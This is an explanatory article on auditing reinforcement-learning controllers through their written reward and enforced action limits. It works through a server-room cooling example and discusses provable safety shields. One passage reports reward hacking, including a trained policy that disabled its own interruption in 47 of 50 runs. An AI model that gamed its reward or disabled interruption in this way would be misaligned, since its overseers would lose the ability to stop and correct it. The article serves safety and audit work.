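# Auditing and constraining learned policies with explicit rewards and action limits

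## What is being audited: a policy, its reward and its permitted actions

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program takes actions, in a simulator or in the real world, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself to get high scores more often. The result is a learned policy, which is a trained function (usually a neural network) that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, lists content recommendation, traffic modelling, clinical trials and electric power among the uses of reinforcement learning.

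Whoever runs or approves a learned policy wants to know how it will behave, but nobody wrote down its rules. People did write down the reward that scored it during training and the limits on the actions it may take, so an audit can start by reading these. Establishing how the policy actually behaves takes further work.

### A server room as the example

Suppose a learned policy controls the cooling of a server room. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the application is real. Gilbert and colleagues describe Google's data-centre cooling as one of the first major uses of reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, and note that Google's test depended on two layers of checks against safety constraints that human operators had defined.

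Every five minutes the policy reads the room temperature x(t), in degrees Celsius, and chooses a change u(t). The temperature then follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where w(t) is a disturbance that the policy does not control, such as a burst of computing or an open door. The change obeys |u| ≤ 0.5 °C and the disturbance |w| ≤ 0.2 °C. If the room stands at 24.0 °C, the policy picks +0.3 and the disturbance comes to −0.1, the next reading is 24.2 °C.

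The state, x, is everything one must know about the system now to predict what an action, u, will do next. In this example, the state is just the temperature, which the policy observes exactly. A real room's state also includes the outside air, the server load and the condition of the fans, and its sensors measure only part of it.

The safe set runs from 18 to 27 °C. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that offer hard guarantees, defines the safe set as all states that fulfil every safety specification. The invented room has only one specification, that its temperature stay within this range. The range is close to the 17.7 to 27 °C that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends, according to ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*. The upper limit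 is a convention rather than a sharp threshold for danger. ASHRAE's letter *Operating temperature of data centers* cites reports of a Facebook site at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft site in Dublin at 35 °C.

The written reward is the formula that scores each step: minus the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, minus λ points for each degree above 25 °C. A step at 25 °C uses 10 kWh, and each degree warmer saves 3 kWh, so

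r(x) = −[10 − 3(x − 25)] − λ · max(0, x − 25)

A step at 24 °C scores −13, a step at 25 °C scores −10, and a step at 26 °C scores −7 − λ. The designers must choose λ, the weight of the penalty for warmth. The saving per degree is much larger than in a real building, where ENERGY STAR estimates it at up to 4% of cooling costs.

Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

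G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count in training. With γ = 0.99, a point earned an hour from now (12 steps) counts for about 0.89 of a point earned now, and a point earned this time tomorrow (288 steps) for about 0.06. A designer who cares about tomorrow's heat needs a γ closer to 1. The training algorithm searches for a policy, usually written π, with a high average return over the disturbances. Concerns such as fan noise or the working life of the compressors affect the policy only to the extent that the reward formula or the simulator includes them.

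### Four things to compare, and the gaps between them

Four things can fail to match one another here. The intended goal is what the designers and the people affected want, such as reliable servers at a modest power bill. The written reward is the formula above. The learned policy is the trained function, whose output at each step is the proposed action. The executed action is what reaches the cooling plant after the enforcement layer passes or alters the proposal. The enforcement layer is the code between the policy and the plant that applies the action limits.

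The specification gap is the difference between the intended goal and the written reward. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes the objective as a proxy for the designer's preferences. Its example is a robot that earns its reward by setting a cup of water in the right place, with no penalty for spilling water over the electronics on the way. The room's formula has a similar omission because it has no term for wear on the plant. Reward hacking is when a policy scores well by exploiting such a gap while doing badly on the intended goal. A test in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) shows how reliably training can produce this behaviour. The task reward favoured pressing a button that disables interruption, and training on that reward alone produced a policy that pressed it in 47 of 50 runs.

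The learning gap is the difference between the written reward and the learned policy, and it can remain even when the reward formula is flawless. Krasowski and colleagues mention that trained policies perform poorly in states unlike those they met in training. They add that a policy may act safely but neglect its task because training settled on some other goal. If the simulated room never rose above 26 °C, for example, no score ever corrected the network's output at 26.5 °C, so its output there is a by-product of what it learned in other states.

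The enforcement gap is the difference between the proposed and the executed action. If the network outputs +0.8 and the enforcement layer reduces it to +0.5, that step counts as an intervention. The gap is intentional, and logging both numbers measures it exactly. An auditor who watches only the thermometer sees the combined effect of the policy and the layer, and may attribute to the policy limits that the layer imposed.

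The first two gaps have older names. In a post announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Their scheme distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers wish for), the design specification (the objective they implement) and the revealed specification (the objective one would infer from behaviour). Many writers on AI alignment use "outer alignment" for the match between the designers' wishes and the implemented objective, and "inner alignment" for the match between the implemented objective and behaviour. Neither set of terms covers the enforcement layer, which is often the most important part when a policy controls machinery and something goes wrong.

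It is useful to distinguish the gaps because the same symptom can require different repairs. If the room stays at 26.8 °C all week, λ may be so small that the formula rewards warmth. In that case the policy is doing what the formula rewards, and more training will only make it do so more consistently. The formula may instead be sound and the training poor, or the policy may keep proposing colder air that a faulty enforcement layer blocks. The temperature log alone is not enough to identify the cause.

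### What inspection can settle

The reward is a one-line formula with units. It equals −10 at 25 °C and −4 − 2λ at 27 °C. Which value is higher depends only on λ, so anyone can work it out by hand before training starts. The policy outputs a single number u every five minutes. As long as the enforcement layer keeps |u| ≤ 0.5 and the disturbance stays within |w| ≤ 0.2, the room temperature cannot change by more than 0.7 °C in one step under any policy.

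The weights of a network give an auditor no such starting point. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes a trained checkpoint as an opaque function from observations to actions. The networks in that study are tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, but one with four inputs and two outputs still has about 4,600 adjustable numbers, none of which has a meaning by itself. The cooling policy has only one input, so an auditor could plot its output against temperature and ignore the weights, but this quickly becomes impractical as sensors are added. Liu sorts each input into four coarse bins, which gives 256 combinations for a task with four inputs; twenty sensors treated the same way would give over a trillion.

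The discussion so far assumes that someone wrote the reward. When a goal is hard to write as a formula, engineers often train a second model on human judgements and use its output as the reward. The auditor then has two opaque functions to examine, the policy and the reward model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied interpretability methods to such reward models and found that they often rely on accidental features of the environment.

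Regulators and researchers have both called for documenting a system's objective. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Annex 4*) requires the technical documentation to cover what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a living document that tracks what a system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice. The document would be updated after deployment, because a system's behaviour can shift once it is in use.

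### Why reading the reward and the limits is not enough

A reward formula ranks outcomes but does not specify how a policy should reach them. For example, ignoring the disturbance, one cooling policy might hold the room at 24 °C while another drives the plant up and down all day, swinging the room between 23.8 and 24.2 °C with a change of 0.4 °C every five minutes. Both average 13 kWh a step, so the written reward gives them the same average score, and both stay within |u| ≤ 0.5. Neither is the best policy available, but training does not guarantee the best one, so nobody could tell from the formula and the limit alone which one came from training.

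*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* reports on 300 policies trained in a small simulated office, using three methods of building a rule about the order of events into training. All 300 satisfied the rule with probability 1 and earned the same task return, but about half collected the coffee first and the rest collected the mail first. The difference is harmless in that office, but neither the return nor the rule would have revealed it if it had mattered.

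Liu trained eight networks from different random starts on each of two standard control tasks and extracted condition–action rules from their logs. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but on fresh states the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. This is a single-author preprint on toy problems, and only four of the eight networks reached the maximum score on one task, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in skill. Still, Liu's logs passed every integrity check, and an accurate record of what a policy did does not show what it would do in a state it has not met.

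The training reward is also a poor way to detect misbehaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, points out that the reward goes up when a model games its objective, so gaming cannot be detected from the reward alone. It recommends a separate audit of logged behaviour. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) advise development teams to assume that the reward gives minimal information about overall behaviour, essentially whether the policy is learning and whether the learning has levelled off.

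### The order of the work

The limits come first, because engineers can derive them from the room's temperature equation, the bound on the disturbance and the safe set, without knowing the reward or the network. Next, engineers build the layer that enforces the limits, which must be in place before any training on the real plant. Then the designers write the reward and somebody else checks it, ideally while λ is still easy to change. Testing the trained policy comes last.

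Imrie and colleagues organize their procedure, AMLAS-RL, similarly. Its six stages are safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment, and each adds evidence to a written safety argument. The team designs the reward function in the training stage, well after setting the safety requirements. If a policy fails verification, the team returns to an earlier stage, and may have to go as far back as the requirements if they were too vague to write a good reward from.

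Monitoring starts after deployment and continues for as long as the policy runs. The 0.2 °C bound on the disturbance is an assumption about the room, and a new rack of servers can make it false even if the network's weights have not changed.

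## Choosing action limits and working out what they guarantee

The server room already has one action limit, |u| ≤ 0.5 °C per step, which is fixed across all states. Engineers could have chosen several other forms of limit. The forms differ in how easily a program can check them and how much we can deduce from them about the room's temperature.

### The forms a limit can take

The simplest limit is a range with a lowest and a highest permitted value. The enforcement layer only has to compare each action with those two values, without memory or a model of the room, so a range is hard to implement incorrectly. But a range permits actions to jump from one end to the other on consecutive steps. For example, the cooling policy that swings the room temperature up and down by 0.4 °C every five minutes takes only actions within the range.

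A limit on the rate of change would stop that policy. If u may differ from its previous value by at most 0.1, a policy at +0.4 can go no lower than +0.3 on the next step, so the compressors don't constantly reverse. But the limit also delays cooling. Suppose the last value of u was +0.5 and the room has reached 26.0 °C. Even a policy that turns towards cooling at once must pass through +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and 0. If the disturbance is +0.2 on every step, the room peaks at 28.1 °C before the cooling catches up. A limit meant to protect the compressors can therefore let the room leave its safe set, so engineers have to check the two requirements together.

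Some equipment has only a few settings, so the natural limit is a short list of actions. With a list such as −0.5, 0 and +0.5, an engineer can check each action in a given state. The list has to contain an action strong enough for the worst state, so smaller actions are not always safer. With a list of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, the strongest cooling at 27 °C cannot offset a disturbance of +0.2, and the room rises to 27.1 °C.

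Engineers who already have a controller they trust can let the learned policy adjust its output by a small amount. Suppose a thermostat rule sets u = 0.5 · (24 − x), which removes half of any departure from 24 °C at each step, and the policy may add or subtract at most 0.1. If the room is d degrees away from 24 °C, the next departure is at most 0.5·|d| + 0.1 + 0.2. This is no more than 0.6 °C whenever |d| is at most 0.6 °C, so a room that starts between 23.4 and 24.6 °C stays in that range whatever the policy does. The guarantee depends on the thermostat rule, however, and the combined controller inherits any faults in that rule. The policy can also do little to improve on the thermostat, because it can never take the room to the warmer temperatures at which the plant uses least electricity.

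The last form is a cap on a running total, such as energy used or compressor starts in a day. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) says that limits on totals are suitable for energy consumption and the overuse of resources, but that avoiding accidents and damage requires limits on every step.

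A limit on a daily total is hard to convert into a limit on each step. Suppose the operators allow 24 degree-steps above 25 °C per day, where one five-minute step at 26 °C uses one degree-step. Split evenly over 288 steps, the allowance is 0.083 °C per step, which would forbid even one step at 26 °C, although a whole hour there uses only half the day's allowance. *FISAR* (2020) calls it infeasible to allocate such an allowance to individual moments. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes recalculating the threshold at every step from the remaining budget and time. The enforcement layer then has to track how much of the budget has been used, and that count becomes part of the state. A strict cap can also conflict with the safe set. If the day's electricity allowance runs out at eight in the evening, the layer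 must either break the cap or let the room warm up.

### The limits in DeepMind's cooling trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a real-world trial that combined most of these forms. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to control the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. At each site, the learned controller alternated daily with the existing rule-based one for three months. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

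Every five minutes the controller chose values for 12 settings. Some were limited to a range, such as 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) for the water temperature of each chiller, and others to a short list, such as zero, one, two or three chillers running. Continuous settings could change only in multiples of a fixed step. No chiller could switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding to turn one off required knowing that the others would suffice for the next two hours. The learned model had a horizon of only 15 minutes, so the team gave that decision to a hand-written rule.

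Luo and colleagues separated constraints on actions from constraints on observations. The 59 action constraints were inequalities that a program could check before sending anything to the plant, so the team could guarantee that they were met. The 24 observation constraints applied to future sensor readings. For example, the highest water temperature over the coming period should not exceed 45 °F. The team could only predict whether an action would satisfy such a constraint, because the result depended on weather, demand and everything else in the building.

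Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks to make that prediction. An action passed if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. If the predicted maximum averaged 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the sum would be 45.1 °F and the action would fail a limit of 45 °F. Disagreement between the networks made the filter stricter, but ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction. Luo and colleagues claim only that the controller respects the observation constraints if the prediction model is correct.

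Getting the constraints right took a lot of work. The facility managers could say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write out every rule in advance. In some control steps, the filters rejected every candidate action, so the system handed control back to the old controller and the engineers had to find out which constraints conflicted. They also found that the old controller was taking actions the constraints forbade the learned one from taking, and they relaxed the limits. An auditor given a list of limits should therefore check that at least one action satisfies all of them in every state the plant can reach.

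*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trial as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's earlier data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is evidence that the two systems are alike but does not document the earlier one.

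### Small permitted steps can add up

With a worst-case drift of 0.7 °C per step, a room that starts at 22 °C can reach 26.9 °C after seven steps. On step 8, 40 minutes after the start, it can reach 27.6 °C and leave the safe set, even if every action was within the limit.

The fixed limit guarantees that no policy, however badly trained, can change the room's temperature by more than 0.7n °C over n steps. If the room starts at 22 °C, it stays safe for at least 35 minutes, which gives operators time to step in. The limit's value depends on whether anyone does so in that time.

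The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the size of a single action. Its flight-control function MCAS, which was conventional software and not a learned policy, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. According to a review of the aircraft by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Repeated commands added up to a deflection that the crew could not counter with the elevator alone. The FAA stated in its airworthiness directive that a single erroneously high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could trigger these repeated commands.

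Before the two fatal crashes, Boeing judged several erroneous activations to be no worse than one because it assumed the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each, according to an official review quoted in Satcom Guru's blog post *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019). The size of each movement also grew during development, from roughly 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per cycle, as AVweb reported in *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*. The redesign allows one activation per event and limits each command according to where the stabilizer will end up, so the size of the permitted movement depends on the stabilizer's current position.

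### A limit that depends on the temperature

The same repair works for the room. To keep the next temperature at or below 27 °C, engineers need x + u + w ≤ 27 for every disturbance within the bound. The worst case is w = +0.2, which gives u ≤ 26.8 − x. At the cold end they need x + u + w ≥ 18 even when w = −0.2, which gives u ≥ 18.2 − x. Combined with the fixed limit, the rule becomes

max(−0.5, 18.2 − x) ≤ u ≤ min(0.5, 26.8 − x)

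Between 18.7 and 26.3 °C, this rule gives the old limit. At 26.5 °C the largest permitted change is +0.3, at 26.8 °C it is zero, and at 27 °C the policy must cool by at least 0.2. The rule tightens over the last 0.7 °C at each end of the range, which is the furthest the room can move in one step. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) puts a similar buffer in front of a hard limit, but constrains the network itself so that, inside the buffer, its own output pushes the system away from the limit.

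We can prove by induction that the rule keeps the room safe for as long as it runs. Suppose the room starts between 18 and 27 °C and is still in that range at some later step.

1. Some action satisfies the rule. If x is below 22.5 °C, u = +0.2 does, and otherwise u = −0.2 does.
2. Whichever permitted action the layer executes, the next temperature is at most x + (26.8 − x) + 0.2 = 27 and at least x + (18.2 − x) − 0.2 = 18.
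3. The room is therefore in the range at the next step too, and the argument repeats.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds for a well-trained policy, an untrained one or one that somebody has tampered with, provided that the enforcement layer works. The range from 18 to 27 °C is an invariant set, which means that from any state in the range, some permitted action keeps the system inside it.

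Krasowski and colleagues give the general form. They define a safety function φ(s,a), which equals 1 if a verification method has shown that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions with φ(s,a) = 1 form the verified set A_φ(s), and

A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A

where A_s(s) contains every action that is in fact safe in that state and A contains all actions. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. Suppose cautious engineers calculate the room's limit for disturbances of 0.3 when the real bound is 0.2. At 26.6 °C their rule allows at most +0.1. A change of +0.2 would have been safe, since it leads to 27.0 °C at worst, but the rule rejects it. That error costs some electricity and no safety.

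An action is verified, written φ(s,a) = 1, only if every state it can lead to meets the safety specification and also has a verified action. A state with at least one verified action is provably safe. By Proposition 1 of Krasowski and colleagues, a system that starts in a provably safe state has a sequence of provably safe actions that keeps it in the safe set until the end of the episode. The proof is the same induction as for the room. No further action is necessary in the last state of a finite episode.

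The proposition shows only that a safe sequence of actions exists. An enforcement layer is needed to keep the policy to it, and can replace an unsafe action, project it onto the nearest safe one or mask it out beforehand. The guarantee also depends on the starting condition. If the plant restarts at 27.5 °C after a power cut, the rule requires u ≤ −0.7, which the fixed limit forbids, so no permitted action remains. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) advises designers to define a fallback for such states, such as a preset action or the safest one available. For an overheated room, that would be full cooling.

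### Testing the assumptions

The proof uses a bound on the disturbance, an exact temperature reading and an equation for the room. Each of these can be false.

#### Larger disturbances

If the disturbance can reach 0.4 instead of 0.2, the upper limit becomes u ≤ 26.6 − x. At 27 °C, the plant must then provide at least 0.4 °C of cooling, which it can do.

If |w| can reach 0.6, recalculation fails. The rule would have to be u ≤ 26.4 − x, which at 27 °C requires u ≤ −0.6, but the fixed limit only allows cooling down to u = −0.5. Even with full cooling, the room can reach 27.1 °C, so no permitted action guarantees that it stays at or below 27 °C. Choosing a lower ceiling doesn't help, because a room at 26 °C under full cooling can still rise to 26.1, then 26.2, and so on for as long as the disturbance lasts.

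Könighofer and colleagues describe a general procedure for finite-state systems that exposes this kind of failure. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the controller does, until there are no more to add. With disturbances of 0.2, the procedure would remove nothing from the room's range of 18 to 27 °C. With disturbances of 0.6, each round would remove another 0.1 °C from each end until no safe state remained. The operators would then need a stronger cooling plant or a self-closing door.

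#### A sensor that reads low

Suppose the sensor reads 0.4 °C low, so its reading is y = x − 0.4, where x is the true temperature. The enforcement layer applies u ≤ 26.8 − y, which is equivalent to u ≤ 27.2 − x. After a disturbance of +0.2, the room can reach 27.4 °C. The log then shows 27.0 °C, and every logged action is within the limit, so an auditor who relies on the same sensor finds nothing wrong.

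If engineers know that the sensor's bias never exceeds 0.4 °C in either direction, they can move both limits inwards by that amount:

18.6 − y ≤ u ≤ 26.4 − y

Because the true temperature is at most y + 0.4, the next true temperature is at most (y + 0.4) + (26.4 − y) + 0.2 = 27 °C. The drawback is that when the sensor is accurate, the margin keeps the room between 18.4 and 26.6 °C. A policy that works near the ceiling then uses about 1.2 kWh more per step because it can't use the top 0.4 °C.

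The margin works smoothly only while the bias is steady. Suppose a room is at 27.0 °C but the sensor reads 26.6, and a technician recalibrates it. The reading jumps to 27.0, and the rule then requires u ≤ −0.6, which is more cooling than the fixed limit allows. Full cooling would still be safe here, since it leaves the room at 26.7 °C at most, but the layer needs an instruction to use it when no allowed action satisfies the rule. Luo and colleagues recorded such a jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' temperature sensors.

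Their trial also shows how a learned policy can adapt to a disagreement between sensors. The 45 °F limit applied to a master sensor in the common water pipe, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F so that the master sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which it was if the master sensor was right. But if that sensor read low, the water really was at 47 °F. Somebody has to check both sensors against a third instrument to find out which had drifted.

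Many systems cannot measure their state directly and rely on an estimate. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) warns that the error can be substantial when a learned perception model produces the estimate. For drones with degraded satellite navigation, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes tightening the limit to allow for the worst true position within the range of uncertainty. The 0.4 °C margin does the same for one temperature. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the error staying within the stated bound.

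#### Delay

Suppose each action takes one extra step to affect the room. At 26.3 °C, with a change of +0.5 °C yet to take effect, the original rule permits another +0.5 °C. The first change and a bad disturbance bring the room to 27.0 °C. The layer then requires cooling, but the second +0.5 °C takes effect first and, with another bad disturbance, brings the room to 27.7 °C.

To correct the rule, engineers must treat the pending action as part of the state. Two disturbances can occur before the new action has taken effect, so the upper limit becomes

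u(t) ≤ 26.6 − x(t) − u(t−1)

This works as long as the temperature plus the pending change is at most 26.8 °C. A room at 26.9 °C with +0.5 pending is still inside the safe set, but the next temperature will be at least 27.2 °C no matter what the controller does. The delay therefore makes the invariant set smaller than the safe set, so checking only whether the room is safe now would catch the problem too late. Bouvier and colleagues make the related point that a limit on a robot's position needs more anticipation if the controller sets acceleration than if it sets velocity, because the robot has to slow down first.

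#### Effects missing from the model

A model can also be wrong about what an action does. Suppose clogged filters halve the plant's cooling. At 27 °C the rule requires a change of −0.2 °C, but the plant delivers only −0.1 °C, and a disturbance of +0.2 °C takes the room to 27.1 °C. If the same disturbance continues, the temperature gradually rises towards 27.2 °C.

Control engineers often handle such errors with a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. For the upper limit of the room, h(x) = 27 − x. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

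h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − κ) · h(x)

where c is a margin for model error and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. With κ = 1, c = 0.2 and a predicted next state of x + u, this is exactly u ≤ 26.8 − x. With κ = 0.5 the rule starts to slow the policy earlier, and at 26 °C it allows only +0.3. The safety condition holds on the real system as long as the true loss from model error stays at or below c. For the clogged filters, a margin of 0.4 is enough. The layer then demands −0.4 at 27 °C, and the −0.2 that arrives cancels the disturbance.

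A margin cannot protect against something the state leaves out. The room's model has a single temperature, but a server in a corner with poor airflow could be at 30 °C while the thermometer reads 25 °C. The proof would still hold, but only for the temperature at the thermometer. Könighofer and colleagues also stress that a guarantee depends on how the state represents the world. Their enforcement layer can prevent a drone from entering a state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly.

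#### Other actors

The disturbance w includes everything that other people and machines do to the room. Suppose the operators install a second cooling controller with the same enforcement rule. At 26.3 °C each may add 0.5 °C, so together with the disturbance they can take the room to 27.5 °C even though both obey their limit. Splitting the allowance so that each may add at most half of 26.8 − x would fix this, but someone has to know about both controllers to do it.

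Designers can treat the other actor as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues did this in a simulation with two drones, where they assumed that the second one was trying to cause a collision, so their guarantee held whatever the second drone did. Such an assumption can make a controller very cautious, and sometimes it leaves no safe action. For example, a car standing in traffic cannot prevent another driver from hitting it. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers therefore often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause. This is a reasonable way to assign fault, but people affected by the system may take "safe" to mean that no harm occurs, which the weaker specification does not guarantee.

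### Hard, probabilistic and average constraints

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety for a constraint c(t) ≤ 0, where t is the step. A hard guarantee means that the constraint holds at every step, and a probabilistic guarantee means that it holds with at least probability p. The lowest level only encourages compliance, either through a penalty or by keeping the expected total cost of a run below a budget. The paper notes that limits on a controller's inputs are usually hard, while limits on states may be soft. The cooling trial had the same division.

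The induction for the room gives a hard guarantee only if the disturbance has a firm bound. Without one, engineers may have to settle for a probability of staying safe, and they must state the period it covers. Suppose each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent. A day has 288 steps, and 0.999^288 is about 0.75, so the room would leave its safe range at least once on about one day in four. Over an unlimited time a violation is certain, which is why Könighofer and colleagues usually calculate the risk for a fixed number of steps.

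Even over a fixed period, an enforcement layer can permit more total risk than the specification allows. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a controller has four steps, and at each one can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over the four steps. A layer that calculates only future risk will permit B on the first step, because choosing A from then on keeps the total at 0.1. It will permit B on each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes B all four times has a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To prevent this, the layer would have to track the risks already taken, which Könighofer and colleagues describe as conservative and hard to compute.

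A high-probability guarantee may also refer to something other than the safety of a run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy its method selects keeps its expected cost within the budget. The paper states that this does not guarantee that every individual run stays within the budget.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines how far an average can differ from individual runs. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, which is under a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. If each run were a day in the server room and each unit of cost were a time step above 27 °C, the room would never exceed 27 °C on 90 of the days and would be too hot for more than eight hours on each of the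 other ten.

They also measured the effect on policies trained with five standard methods, in simulations where a robot has to reach goals among hazards. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and calculated the average cost of the worst ten. On the task that all five methods attempted, again with a budget of 25, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also performed poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9. Three of the other methods had returns of about 25, but their mean costs exceeded the budget.

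Tetteh and Fleming tried training with four kinds of tighter constraint on these tasks, including some that penalized the worst runs directly, but the robot's return collapsed before its worst runs came within budget. In simulated locomotion, they found policies that performed well and were safe even in the worst tenth of runs. They suggest that the difference depends on whether a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful, which was rare among the dense hazards.

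An average constraint can still be the right choice. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, because they require accurate models and make a system more cautious. It considers soft constraints adequate for preferences and for violations the system can recover from, and recommends soft constraints in training and hard limits in operation. For the server room, a monthly electricity budget can be an average constraint. The 27 °C limit is less clear-cut, because some data centres run hotter without apparent harm. The operators could reasonably accept an occasional reading of 27.2 °C and set the hard limit at the temperature where servers start to shut down, but they would have to redo the calculation for that temperature and record which of the two limits the proof covers.

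## Enforcing the limits, in training and in operation

The rule u ≤ 26.8 − x keeps the room at or below 27 °C only if the enforcement layer applies it at every step. Suppose the room is at 26.5 °C and the policy proposes +0.5. The permitted range is −0.5 to +0.3, and the proposal could take the room to 27.2 °C. The layer can replace the proposal with another safe action, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask unsafe actions beforehand so that the policy cannot choose +0.5. Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 published works into these three categories. All three methods keep the room within its limit, but they leave it at different temperatures and affect training differently.

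### Replacement, projection and masking

Replacement follows the formula

executed action = u if φ(x,u) = 1, and ψ(x) otherwise

where φ is the safety function and ψ, the replacement function, always returns a safe action. In this basic form ψ depends only on the state, so it makes no difference whether the policy proposed +0.31 or +0.5. One common choice for ψ is a failsafe controller, which for the room would be full cooling at −0.5. Another is a random draw from the permitted range, which at 26.5 °C averages −0.1. The random draw requires the layer to know the whole permitted range, whereas a failsafe controller needs only one safe action. Krasowski and colleagues consider the failsafe controller the only workable choice when there is too little time to calculate the range.

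Some designs keep the executed action closer to the policy's proposal. In one that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the policy outputs a ranked list of actions and the layer executes the highest-ranked safe one. In another, the layer checks random actions near the proposal and executes the closest safe one, or a failsafe action if none is safe.

Projection always picks the closest safe action:

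executed action = the û that minimizes |û − u|, subject to φ(x,û) = 1

At 26.5 °C, projection turns +0.5 into +0.3. With a single action, it clips the value at the limit. With several actions, it has to solve an optimization problem to find the nearest safe combination. Suppose the policy controls two cooling units whose changes add up, and it proposes +0.4 for one and +0.2 for the other. The total of +0.6 exceeds the limit of +0.3, and the nearest safe pair is +0.25 and +0.05.

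Masking acts before the policy chooses. For a short list of actions, the layer sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s,a) · π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all safe actions b)

If the list is −0.5, 0 and +0.5, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, masking removes +0.5 and the other two probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75.

For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the policy's whole range into the permitted one. At 26.5 °C the range from −0.5 to +0.5 has to fit between −0.5 and +0.3, so

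executed action = 0.8 · (u + 0.5) − 0.5

This turns +0.5 into +0.3. It also changes two actions that were already safe, turning 0 into −0.1 and +0.3 into +0.14. A log that counts every difference between proposed and executed action as an intervention would therefore record one on almost every step near the limit.

Their version also requires the two ranges to have the same centre. At 26.5 °C, this would shrink the permitted range to between −0.3 and +0.3 and rule out the strongest cooling. At 27 °C, where the room must cool by at least 0.2, no range centred on zero is safe.

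The table shows what each method does with the proposal of +0.5 at 26.5 °C. The last column gives the permitted range for the next step if the disturbance is as warm as possible.

| Method | Executed change (°C) | Next temperature (°C) | Permitted range after that (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, full cooling | −0.5 | 25.8 to 26.2 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Replacement, random | −0.5 to +0.3 | 25.8 to 27.0 | −0.5 to −0.2 at the narrowest |
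| Projection | +0.3 | 26.6 to 27.0 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Masking, rescaled | +0.3 | 26.6 to 27.0 | −0.5 to −0.2 |

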